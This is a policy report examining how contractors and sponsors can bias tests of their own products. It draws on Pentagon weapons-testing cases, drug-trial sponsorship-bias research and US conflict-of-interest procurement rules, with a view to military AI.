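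GAO studied DOT&E's effect on 13 weapons and found that the office consistently asked for more testing, while the services asked for less and accepted more risk. Two of its demands show what this could achieve:

- It required soldiers to carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some of the missiles then failed to leave their launch tubes, and the Army redesigned the faulty part.
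- For a new radar on the AWACS surveillance aircraft, it insisted that service personnel learn to operate the contractor's system for extracting test data. The contractor then no longer handled the evidence about its own product.

The services often considered the extra tests unnecessary or too expensive. A Pentagon advisory panel complained in 1993 that DOT&E was keeping contractors out of operational tests even where the services thought contractors were needed. Two years later a House committee tried to abolish the office, but the Senate unanimously backed it and the office survived.

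DOT&E could not stop a purchase. It judged the M1A2 tank unreliable and unsafe, because the turret sometimes moved, and the machine gun sometimes fired, without a command. The Pentagon approved full-rate production anyway. Design changes eventually fixed the safety problems, but it took two more rounds of testing to show this. The Pentagon also approved full-rate production of Joint STARS, a surveillance aircraft that had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria and needed more testing on the other 53.

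### The Bradley and live-fire tests

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, explosive ammunition and anti-tank missiles into battle. GAO warned in 1987 that a round that penetrated the armour and hit the ammunition or missiles could destroy the vehicle and kill everyone in it. The result of a test shot therefore depends heavily on where the testers aim and what they have stored inside.

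In live-fire tests, crews fire real weapons at a vehicle to see how well it and its occupants would survive. The Army chose the conditions for the first Bradley tests, ran the tests and wrote the report. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that those conditions had made the vehicle look less vulnerable, and that the Army had left out how many soldiers would probably die when a missile or shell hit it. According to GAO, a Pentagon official who monitored the tests had reported that most anti-armour weapons did considerable damage.

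The Army began a second phase in March 1986 but suspended it over a disagreement with the Pentagon, GAO reported that November. Congress then ordered live-fire and operational tests of the Bradley, especially of modifications meant to protect the crew. In 1986 it also made live-fire testing a general legal requirement, which is part of the legislation DOT&E works under today.

The new tests had weaknesses too. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the Army did not plan to fire enough rounds from some likely enemy weapons to get statistically significant results, and that it would fill the gaps with computer models. But the vehicle got safer. By 1990 the Army's improvements included thicker armour, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, and changes to how the vehicle stored fuel and ammunition, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990).

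GAO criticized the Army, not the manufacturer, for the test conditions. The Army had its own reasons to want a good result, since it had already committed itself to the vehicle.

### Software for telling warheads from decoys

The closest precedent for judging a military algorithm comes from missile defence. In the 1990s the Pentagon paid competing companies to develop a kill vehicle, a device that destroys an enemy warhead by crashing into it above the atmosphere. The vehicle needed software to tell the warhead from balloons and other decoys that an enemy might release beside it. Boeing built one of the candidates, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software.

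The software worked rather like the imaginary video tool that finds military vehicles. A sensor measured the infrared radiation from each object. The software picked out features of each signal, compared them with reference data on how a warhead and each type of decoy were expected to look, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

Boeing wrote the performance requirements for the sensor's first test in space, in June 1997, then waived most of them before the flight because it already knew that the sensor had problems. The government considered the flight an early experiment and did not plan to award a contract on the result, which makes the waiver less suspicious. But without most of the requirements, the companies could describe the outcome in their own words.

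The government's programme office ran the flight, in which the sensor observed a mock warhead and eight decoys. Boeing processed the signals afterwards, and one of its engineers tracked the objects by hand because the tracking software was not ready. TRW then ran its recognition software on the results.

In August 1997 Boeing and TRW called their missile defence test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", and reported that the software had identified the warhead. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reports that the sensor had not cooled properly and that its rate of false alarms was more than 200 times the limit Boeing had set. The companies disclosed both problems in a longer report that month, but did not disclose in writing until April 1998 that TRW's result was based on only about a third of the signals.

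TRW said that most of the missing signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. A review team understood that the final seconds were missing because the objects were leaving the sensor's view, but GAO found that the data had been cut off several seconds before that happened. Boeing said instead that the images had blurred as the sensor flew past. When TRW analysed a few more seconds, one decoy began to rise in the ranking, although the warhead stayed first. GAO could not determine whether a decoy would have ranked first if TRW had included all the usable data.

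By then TRW was facing a lawsuit. Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer there, had told the company in February 1996 that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features it was supposed to. TRW fired Schwartz in March. In April Schwartz sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf, and later added allegations about the flight test.

Two groups reviewed the software while the government investigated. A companion GAO report, also called *Missile Defense* (2002), examined how independent they were. The first was Nichols Research, which was already helping the project office supervise the kill-vehicle contracts. Nichols tested the software on simulated objects and found that it met Boeing's requirements in nearly all cases. But Nichols had given the software perfect information about how the objects would look, which would not be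 available in a real attack.

A Pentagon investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme office asked for a second review from the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group that the missile-defence organisation had maintained since 1988. The team's members came from federally funded research centres, which exist to give the government independent advice, and the office considered that a sufficient safeguard. But the office had chosen its own long-standing adviser to investigate a claim that could embarrass its programme, and it gave the team two months.

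The five scientists on the review wrote their own version of the software's main functions and got essentially the same result as TRW. But they used the same third of the signals, which Boeing and TRW had already processed, and built their reference data from 200 of TRW's simulations. If the companies had made a mistake preparing the data, the scientists would have repeated it. A member of the team replied that Schwartz had not accused the companies of tampering with the raw data. GAO concluded that the team had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

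The scientists did call the software fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if the real objects did not closely match the predictions. That weakness would worry a buyer of AI today. In the flight, one balloon had only partly inflated.

The Department of Justice decided in March 1999 not to join the lawsuit, relying mainly on the two reviews. The following year Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused the companies and the programme office of tampering with data to hide the system's inability to recognise decoys. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO found no fraud. GAO concluded that the companies had told the project office about the main results and limitations, but it criticised words such as "excellent" because they had no agreed meaning. GAO did not rerun the software either, because it lacked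 the engineers and computers, so five years after the flight nobody independent had checked the result from the raw data.

TRW's software never entered service. Boeing took over management of the whole missile-defence programme in April 1998 and chose a rival kill vehicle from Raytheon. The Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's version in 2000. So although the companies set their own requirements and prepared the evidence for their own reviewers, there is no sign that this put a worse system into service.

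The programme's next tests were easier, with one decoy instead of eight. An expert panel had advised the Pentagon to show that it could hit a simple target before adding decoys. Boeing and TRW also wanted fewer decoys, but Raytheon had already prepared for the full set and asked to keep it, partly because a change would have meant revising its software.

### When Boeing helped manage an Army programme

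In 2003 the Army hired Boeing, working with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), to manage Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles, drones and sensors linked by a new network. The expected cost later passed $200 billion, according to GAO. Nextgov's *Army, FCS integrator relationship troubles GAO* (2007) reported that the Army argued it lacked the people and technical expertise to manage the programme alone.

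*Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2009) reports that Boeing, as "lead systems integrator", helped the Army define the systems as well as develop and integrate them. Boeing and SAIC also ran the selection of other suppliers. Boeing (2003) announced that they had chosen 21 by late August 2003, and that the Army had taken part and approved the procedure. A company in that position knows which requirements its partners can meet, and it can influence both the requirements and the choice of partners.

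GAO warned in 2007 that the Army had become dependent on Boeing's staff and skills and might be less able to supervise the company. GAO did not identify any requirement that Boeing had weakened or any test that Boeing had biased. The Pentagon broke up the programme in 2009, before a final operational test could show whether either had happened.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2008, Congress had already barred the Pentagon from giving the integrator's role on a major system to any new company after 1 October 2010. The ban removed a conflict of interest, but it did not address the Army's reason for hiring Boeing, which was a shortage of engineers.

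### A headset without a pass mark

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is an augmented-reality headset for soldiers that Microsoft developed before Anduril took over the contract. Programme officials made user acceptance one of their core measures because the headset is useless if soldiers refuse to wear it. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) reports that the Army's testers surveyed soldiers who had used IVAS in operational tests, and that the programme changed the design in response.

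Officials had not decided how much soldier acceptance of the headset was enough. If 60 of every 100 soldiers said they would take it into combat, the headset would pass if the Army required 50 but fail if it required 70. Without a set number, officials could call the result encouraging and continue the program.

FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B* reported that Pentagon auditors had warned the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset soldiers might not want to use. The Army called that claim "inflammatory". Its head of acquisition, Douglas Bush, also rejected the call for an Army-wide policy for defining user acceptance, arguing that the Army already had one, according to Army Times' *DOD audit says Army's $22 billion mixed-reality goggle needed more soldier input* (2022).

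The lack of a pass mark was more serious because the Army had signed the production contract before the audit began (Roque, 2022). Microsoft benefited from the omission, at least for a while, but the auditors blamed Army officials for it and did not say the company had asked for it. Engineers could still use the surveys to see what to fix, but the Army could not use them to decide when to stop buying.

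### The Army's own software against Palantir's

In 2012 the Army faced accusations of biasing a test against Palantir. The Army was developing an intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), with Northrop Grumman as the main contractor. Some units in Afghanistan wanted Palantir's commercial software instead, because soldiers said it helped them find roadside bombs.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command surveyed how well Palantir's software was working in Afghanistan. Its 50-page report, dated 25 April, praised the software and criticised the Army's system, DCGS-A, as too slow at processing data. On 29 June the colonel in charge of the Army's Operational Test Command withdrew the report and replaced it with one dated May. The Washington Times (2012) reported that staff were told in a memo to destroy every copy of the April version, and that the replacement was less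 favourable to Palantir and less critical of DCGS-A.

The Army replaced a favourable report on Palantir with a less favourable one. In written answers published by TheBlaze (2014), it said it did this so that the report "properly reflected the strengths and weaknesses of Palantir". The Army's investigating officer, who was examining his own service, did not find that anyone had improperly tried to promote DCGS-A. Representative Duncan Hunter, who had accused the Army of protecting its own product, rejected that conclusion and blamed "undue influence", The Washington Times reported. The Army's motive remains in dispute.

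After DCGS-A's operational test, DOT&E judged the system not effective, not suitable and not survivable, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2013). The Army removed the part that handled top-secret intelligence, which had caused many of the problems, and demonstrated fixes for critical security flaws. It approved the system for full deployment in December 2012, Nextgov's *Army greenlights controversial intelligence system* (2012) reported. The Army therefore approved a smaller system than the one it had set out to test, though removing a part that doesn't work can be an honest solution.

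Palantir later sued the Army over its buying rules and eventually became a main contractor for the same system. Its version was then tested less than the one it had challenged. DOT&E (2022) found that the Army could not determine from its planned data whether the software's picture of the battlefield was accurate or complete. A year later, the Army had still not run an operational test of that version, apart from cybersecurity tests of its cloud component (DOT&E, 2023). Palantir had once benefited from an outspoken test report, but there was now little independent evidence about its own product. Nothing in DOT&E's account suggests that Palantir asked for less testing.

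### How common are tilted tests?

Officials and established suppliers can bias a test as easily as a new seller can. The Army had money or reputation at stake when it chose the conditions for the Bradley tests, discarded trials of the Sergeant York and replaced the Palantir report. Keeping companies out of testing would not have prevented any of these problems. It would have helped more in the TRW case, where the reviewers depended on data the companies had prepared.

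These cases cannot show how often such problems occur. They are well known because something went wrong and somebody, such as a fired engineer or a member of Congress, complained. Lockheed Martin's unfinished F-35 simulator also became famous because it failed. Successful tests with heavy company involvement rarely lead to hearings, and neither do bad tests that nobody notices.

Counting scandals can make the more reliable kind of test look worse. Suppose companies help run 200 tests, of which 10 are badly flawed, and officials run another 40 alone, of which 4 are badly flawed. The public hears of 10 scandals involving companies and only 4 without them, but 10 percent of the officials' tests were badly flawed, compared with 5 percent of the tests companies helped run.

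GAO's 1997 study comes closest to a measure of frequency. In 5 of its 13 cases, DOT&E and the service drew different conclusions from the same weapon's tests, and DOT&E's were often less favourable. But GAO picked the 13 by judgement from about 200 programmes, to cover a variety of weapons and stages of testing, so 5 in 13 can't be treated as the rate for the whole Pentagon. The disagreements were also between two groups of officials, so they don't show whether a company's involvement makes a favourable result more likely. To find out, researchers would need to compare many tests with and without company involvement, including uneventful ones, and the military publishes too few results to do this.

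## What do drug trials show about companies testing their own products?

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own medicines, and universities and governments pay for others. Most published trials name their funders, so medical researchers have been able to compare how often each group of trials favours the product. This comparison is missing for weapons. Researchers call the tendency of company-funded studies to favour the company's product "sponsorship bias".

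### How often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence, published a review of this research in 2017. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

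The review found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how well researchers assigned patients to treatments at random or kept track of them afterwards. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is taking which drug. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. An auditor who only checked whether a company followed good procedure could miss this bias.

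Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Another possible explanation is that companies have more successes because they fund the most promising drugs.

One way to reduce that problem is to compare only trials that address similar questions. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that had done this for 2,725 trials. Overall, it found no statistically significant difference in estimated treatment effects between commercially funded trials and the rest. But in the studies that had also sorted trials by whether the funder could influence them, trials with a high risk of influence exaggerated the treatment's effect by 12 percent on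 average, with a margin of error from 3 to 21 percent.

Lundh and the other researchers said this finding needed confirmation. Some of them also helped assemble a database of 4,936 trials. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report the database's first, preliminary result, which suggests that commercially funded trials exaggerate effects by about 10 percent. That figure comes from only one of the 17 studies in the database, and about a third of the trials did not report who paid for them.

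If the 2023 finding is right, a company's control over a trial matters more than its funding. Companies rarely give up that control. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in The Lancet, a leading medical journal. Academics had entered the data without help from the sponsor or a contract research firm in only one of them.

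*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examines 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Industry analysts were involved in 47 percent of them, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. The study reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The last two figures may be high partly because doctors cite successful trials more often.

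### Two drugs that each beat the other

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia directly with each other. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors read summaries of 30 company-funded trials, with the drugs' names and doses removed, and judged which drug each summary favoured. They found that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug.

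Eli Lilly paid for five trials of its drug olanzapine against Janssen's risperidone, and olanzapine won all five. Janssen paid for four, and risperidone won three, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments*. Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* describes a much later trial in China that randomly assigned 3,067 hospital patients to one of seven antipsychotics. The response rate was 68 percent for both olanzapine and risperidone, according to NEI's *Efficacy and Tolerability of Antipsychotics for Acute Schizophrenia*.

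Heres and colleagues then read the full reports, looking for choices that could have helped the sponsor. The clearest was the choice of dose. Studies from the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Some of the manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 milligrams. Competitors' trials consistently used higher doses of risperidone, and some allowed up to 12 milligrams. Trials of olanzapine often stopped at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose.

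The choice of patients could matter too. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients had probably tried it already without success. If a trial included many such patients, risperidone would start at a disadvantage. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded these patients.

Some trials set a low pass mark for showing that a new drug was about as good as an older one. The new drug needed just over 60 percent of the older drug's effect to count as equivalent. Some papers described in detail the results that favoured the sponsor and mentioned unfavourable ones in a sentence at the end. Researchers also presented the same trial on several conference posters with different lead authors, which could make one trial look like several.

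Heres and colleagues considered most of these choices subtle and said there was no proof that they had changed any result. An earlier review, Safer's *Design and Reporting Modifications in Industry-Sponsored Comparative Psychopharmacology Trials*, sorted similar choices into 13 categories and found "strong circumstantial evidence" that marketing goals motivated them.

### The trials that doctors never saw

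The effects of leaving failed trials unpublished are easier to show, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a record of them. A company seeking approval for a drug must report every mid-stage and late-stage trial to the FDA, whatever the result. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so a company can't hide a failed trial from the agency or secretly change what the trial was meant to measure.

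Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants:

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published, in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | (does not apply) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |

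Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48, or 94 percent, appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials positive, or 51 percent. On average, the drugs looked 32 percent more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had withheld the failed trials or the journals had rejected them.

In a 2022 update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By then, journals and Congress had begun requiring companies to register their trials publicly. The exaggeration was about half as large as before, and disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. But of the 15 trials the FDA had not judged positive, only 7 were reported accurately in journals.

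For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, journals published the two successful trials but none of the five unsuccessful ones. Two unsuccessful trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared in a single paper with a positive result. The paper combined their data and changed the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out. Turner and colleagues calculated that combining the trials would not have produced a positive result without that change.

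### The same drugs under different sponsors

None of these studies fully rules out the possibility that companies fund trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) comes closest by comparing how the same pairs of drugs performed under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

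Paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows how Oostrom measured the effect. In trials involving its maker, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, compared with 31 percent of those on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In other trials the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a gap of 2 points. The difference associated with sponsorship was therefore 14 points.

Oostrom applied this approach to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's advantage over the alternatives in its trial was 49 percent larger, on average, when its maker was involved. A maker counted as involved if it had paid for the trial or an author had ties to it, but the effect remained when Oostrom left out trials where the only link was an author's declared conflict of interest. When Oostrom compared company-funded trials only with one another, the effect rose to 83 percent.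 This makes sense because in those comparisons each drug's maker had a reason to favour its own product.

Oostrom then looked for causes. Differences in features such as dose, trial length and patients' age explained only about 4 percent of the effect, though the margin of error extended to 45 percent. Unpublished trials seemed to matter far more. Oostrom estimated that including them would remove between 50 and 90 percent of the effect, depending on how many were missing. These rough estimates assume that the missing trials resemble the few unpublished ones Oostrom could find.

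Comparing identical pairs of drugs leaves out any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak competitor. Oostrom found that companies did choose weaker competitors, so the 49 percent does not cover everything a sponsor can do to influence the results. The finding may not apply to all medicines. The effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone, which made up about a quarter of the data. Psychiatrists also measure improvement by rating patients' behaviour, which leaves more room for judgement than a blood test does.

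Even so, other researchers have found similar patterns in other fields. Bero and colleagues studied 192 trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Company-funded trials comparing two statins were 20 times more likely to favour the sponsor's drug than its competitor, according to Pink Sheet's *Companies find their products are best*. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 experiments funded only by industry found a harmful effect, compared with 7 of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry money. These studies did not compare identical products under different sponsors, so they are weaker evidence than Oostrom's, but they suggest that the bias is not limited to psychiatry.

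It is less certain that the bias put worse drugs on the market. Oostrom calculated that removing it would have lowered the approval rate for the drugs in the study from 77 to 70 percent, meaning two fewer approvals. The estimate assumes that better trial results directly cause approvals and that the FDA had not already allowed for the bias. The FDA had seen many failed trials that doctors had not, so it may have been harder to mislead.

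### Who writes the guidelines for doctors?

A trial usually tests one product, whereas a clinical guideline covers how doctors should treat a whole disease. Some expert panels also decide who counts as having the disease. Their work is closer to writing military doctrine or setting a pass mark than to running a test.

*Relationships Between Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Choudhry, Stelfox and Detsky, 2002) surveyed 192 people who had written 44 clinical guidelines. Of the 100 who replied, 87 had some tie to the drug industry, such as research funding or consulting work. For 59 percent, those ties included a company whose drugs their own guideline considered. Only 7 percent thought their ties had influenced their own recommendations, but 19 percent thought their co-authors' ties had. About half of those surveyed did not reply, so the true share with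 ties could be higher or lower.

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) looked at 16 publications in which panels had reviewed the definitions of common conditions. Ten of the panels proposed changes that would widen a definition, and one proposed narrowing it. The effect of the other five was unclear. Some changes lowered the threshold for diagnosis, while others created a new category of people at risk of the disease. On the 14 panels that disclosed members' interests, an average of 75 percent of members had ties to industry.

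A wider definition of a disease can increase drug sales without anyone making a claim about a particular drug. Suppose two million people have a blood measurement above the threshold for a disease, and a panel lowers the threshold so that another million qualify. Every company that sells a treatment for the disease then has 50% more potential patients. A military rule that AI must screen all drone video would similarly help every company selling such software, even if the people who wrote it never mentioned a product.

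But the ties do not prove that industry caused the changes. Most panels had so many members with industry ties that Moynihan and colleagues had few independent panels for comparison. Widening a definition can also be medically justified if early treatment prevents strokes or heart attacks. Companies seek out leading specialists as consultants, so a panel of leading specialists will tend to have many ties whatever it decides.

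Comparisons of clinical guidelines with and without industry ties have been inconclusive. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) combined four studies covering 86 guidelines in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews*. Guidelines whose authors had conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the product, but the margin of error ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may have been no difference. As with military doctrine, researchers can easily show that people with industry ties took part, but it is harder to show that those ties changed the text.

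### Would weapons testing have more bias or less?

Medicine and defence differ in ways that could increase or reduce sponsorship bias.

The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug. The Pentagon's operational test office can report that a weapon does not work, but it cannot stop the purchase. The official who can stop it belongs to the department that wants the weapon, so a biased test is more likely to affect a purchase. Still, the FDA's power has limits. It approved vilazodone in 2011 although most of the drug's trials had been unsuccessful. In Oostrom's study, 86 percent of the data come from papers published after the drug's approval. Companies use such trials partly to produce marketing material, so much of the measured bias arose after the regulator had made its main decision.

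Secrecy also makes bias more likely, because it reduces the chance that anyone will notice it. Janssen could test Eli Lilly's drug and publish the result, and outsiders could then compare both companies' trials. An arms maker usually can't buy a rival's missile to test, and many government test reports are classified. General-purpose AI models are a partial exception, since competitors and academics can test the public versions, but the results may not apply to versions adapted for military use.

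Unpublished trials explain much of the bias in medicine, but they might be a smaller problem in defence, at least when the government runs the tests. If the Army tests the imaginary video tool itself, it has all the results, whether or not a journal publishes them. But makers often run developmental tests themselves. A company that runs ten of these tests and shows the Army only the best three is doing much the same as a drug company that publishes only its successes.

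Weapons also go through far fewer trials, which makes a biased verdict more likely. The 12 antidepressants in the 2008 study were tested in 74 trials, with more than 12,000 patients in total. The Army judged the Sergeant York gun on 51 half-hour trials. When there are so few trials, removing a handful can change the verdict, and researchers rarely have enough similar tests to compare.

An enemy may respond to a new weapon with jamming or decoys, whereas depression does not adapt to a new drug. Weapons testers therefore have to guess what the enemy will do, and a company can argue for the tactics its product handles best. If the weapon later fails, the company can blame a change in tactics that nobody could have predicted. These opportunities make bias more likely. However, war also produces evidence that no company controls. When American drones failed against fairly basic jamming in Ukraine,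 the problem could not stay hidden for long, though an army at peace might not have discovered it for years.

Having one large, expert buyer should make bias less likely. A patient can't demand a drug company's raw data, but the Pentagon can write access to test data into a contract, run its own tests and give the next order to another company. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon for decades also has much to lose if it misleads its customer. These safeguards depend on the Pentagon having other suppliers to turn to and enough experts to use its powers, and GAO's findings on staffing give reason to doubt that it has enough experts.

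An army that accepts a bad weapon may lose soldiers and battles, which should also favour honest testing. But the people a fault would harm seldom plan the test. A programme manager may worry more about next year's budget than about a war that might never come, while a crew in a vulnerable vehicle would gladly accept a delay. The Army chose lenient conditions for the first Bradley tests even though its own soldiers would ride in the vehicle. Mistakes also harm civilians, who have no say in what the tests measure.

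Nobody can tell from this list whether military tests are more biased than drug trials, because that depends on the size of each effect, and no equivalent measurements exist for military AI. To repeat Oostrom's study, researchers would need many tests of the same AI systems under different sponsors, all scored the same way. Repeating the 2008 antidepressant study would require a complete list of tests, including those companies never reported.

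The Pentagon's closest equivalent to the drug-trial evidence is a pair of results for the same system, one from developmental tests that the maker helped run and one from operational tests. A lower score in the operational tests would not prove that the developmental tests were biased, because the operational testers may have chosen harder conditions.

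## Which rules stop sellers from judging their own products?

American law forbids a company that helped develop a weapon to set the criteria for that weapon's operational test. But the ban covers only one of the stages at which a seller can influence how its product is judged, and it may not apply to the ways the Pentagon buys much of its AI. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also shrunk the office that oversees these tests and told its staff to field AI faster.

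### The ban on contractors in operational tests

Congress passed the main law, now section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 1989. It generally keeps a major weapon out of full-rate production until initial operational testing is over, and a trial based only on simulation or paperwork does not count. After the test, the director of the operational test office reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense may add comments, but Congress must receive the director's report unaltered.

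The same section contains three bans on companies:

- The maker's employees may not take part in conducting the operational test of a major weapon programme. The ban doesn't apply to the extent that the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat.
- The director may not hire an adviser on a test who helped develop, build or test that system for the military. The director can waive this ban in writing if there are enough safeguards for impartiality, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver.
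- A contractor that helped develop, produce or test a system for the military may not be involved "(in any way)" in setting the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating results in the operational test. Since 1992 Congress has exempted firms whose only role was testing for the government. The section provides no waiver.

If the imaginary video tool belonged to a major weapon programme, its engineers would not be allowed to fly the test missions or write the rule for discarding failed flights. A firm that had labelled the tool's training footage could not write that rule either, because it would have helped develop the tool, but a firm that had only tested the tool for the Army could write it.

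The ban on the maker's staff covers only major programmes. The ban on setting criteria is not explicitly limited to them, though a lawyer for a smaller programme might argue that "the operational test and evaluation" means the test that major programmes must pass.

Both bans also apply late in the process. Operational testers usually work from the requirement, and section 4171 does not stop a company from influencing the requirement. When Ford chose which of the Sergeant York's lesser requirements to trade away for a lower price, for example, it was not setting operational test criteria. The section also leaves companies free to run developmental tests, publish benchmarks and help write doctrine.

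### Rules on companies with conflicting interests

The rules on organizational conflicts of interest start earlier, when the government is still deciding what to buy. They are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases, and they deal with a company's other work that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. The law firm Wiley's *Newly Enacted Legislation Calls for Updates to the FAR’s OCI Rules* lists three familiar types of conflict. The video tool could produce all of them:

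- Biased ground rules: a consultant writes the specification for the tool and then bids to supply it.
- Impaired objectivity: the Army pays a company to assess several tools, one of which is the company's own.
- Unequal access to information: a company that helps run the competition sees its rivals' test results before it bids.

Under the regulation's long-standing text, a company that writes the complete specification for an existing type of product generally can't supply that product for a time afterwards. Officials also can't pay a company to evaluate its own bid or a competitor's unless there are safeguards to keep the evaluation objective.

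The exceptions let companies do a good deal of drafting. Officials can ask a seller for the specifications of its own product. Companies acting as industry representatives can help write a specification if officials supervise and control the work. A firm that develops a new system can usually also produce it, because the regulation treats its head start as unavoidable and not unfair. An agency head can also waive the general rules when applying them would not be in the government's interest.

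These exceptions make sense because the engineers who build a system are often the only people who can describe it accurately. But the exceptions depend on officials who understand the draft well enough to control it.

In the *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act* (2022), Congress told the council that writes the regulation to define the three types of conflict, give examples of others such as undue influence, and write standard contract clauses. The council had withdrawn an earlier proposal in March 2021 because so much time had passed since it was published. In January 2025, two years after the Act, it published a new proposal in the Federal Register (2025). This would have moved the rules from Part 9 of the regulation, which covers contractors' qualifications, to a new subpart of Part 3.

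President Trump then ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation. The first four formal proposals, published on 23 June 2026, cover Part 3, among others, but not Part 9, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). Part 3 deals with improper business practices and personal conflicts of interest, as Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026) explains. A personal conflict might involve an employee who owns shares in a bidder, whereas an organizational conflict arises from the company's own business. Almost four years after Congress asked for new rules, two more packages of proposals are due, and it is unclear whether they will include the January 2025 text.

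The White House budget office (OMB) argues that decades of accumulated requirements have made federal buying slow and confusing. When it announced the proposals, OMB (2026) promised a system that is "clearer, faster, and better aligned with mission needs" and a public review of the rules at least every four years. It said a lighter approach to audits was already saving months on low-risk settlements and leaving more time for risky ones. If so, officials might also have more time to look for conflicts of interest.

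Companies can comment on the rewrite, including any changes to the rules that restrain them. *Decoding the FAR Rewrite*, another Wiley guide, says the government asked industry for views before the formal process began, with a deadline of 12 January 2026. Anyone can respond to the formal proposals, and Hogan Lovells says a public page called "You Said, We Did" tracks how officials deal with the comments. An outsider can therefore compare what a company asked for with what it got, which is rarely possible with an Army manual.

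### Advisory committees and the AI testing manual

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which EPIC used to open the National Security Commission on AI's meetings, also requires committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints. Agencies must take steps to keep any special interest from inappropriately influencing a committee's advice. The Act doesn't bar sellers from membership. A separate criminal law bars members who count as government employees, even part-time ones, from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances, but officials can grant waivers.

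The Act covers groups such as the Defense Innovation Board. It generally does not cover individual advisers to officials or firms that advise the government under contract. MPRI could therefore draft an Army manual without holding a public meeting, and the AI laboratories can brief the Pentagon on future risks in private.

The Pentagon wrote the rules most specific to AI. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It fills a gap left by section 4171, which dates from a time when weapons changed much more slowly than software does now. But the manual is an internal order, so the department can revise it or make exceptions without asking Congress.

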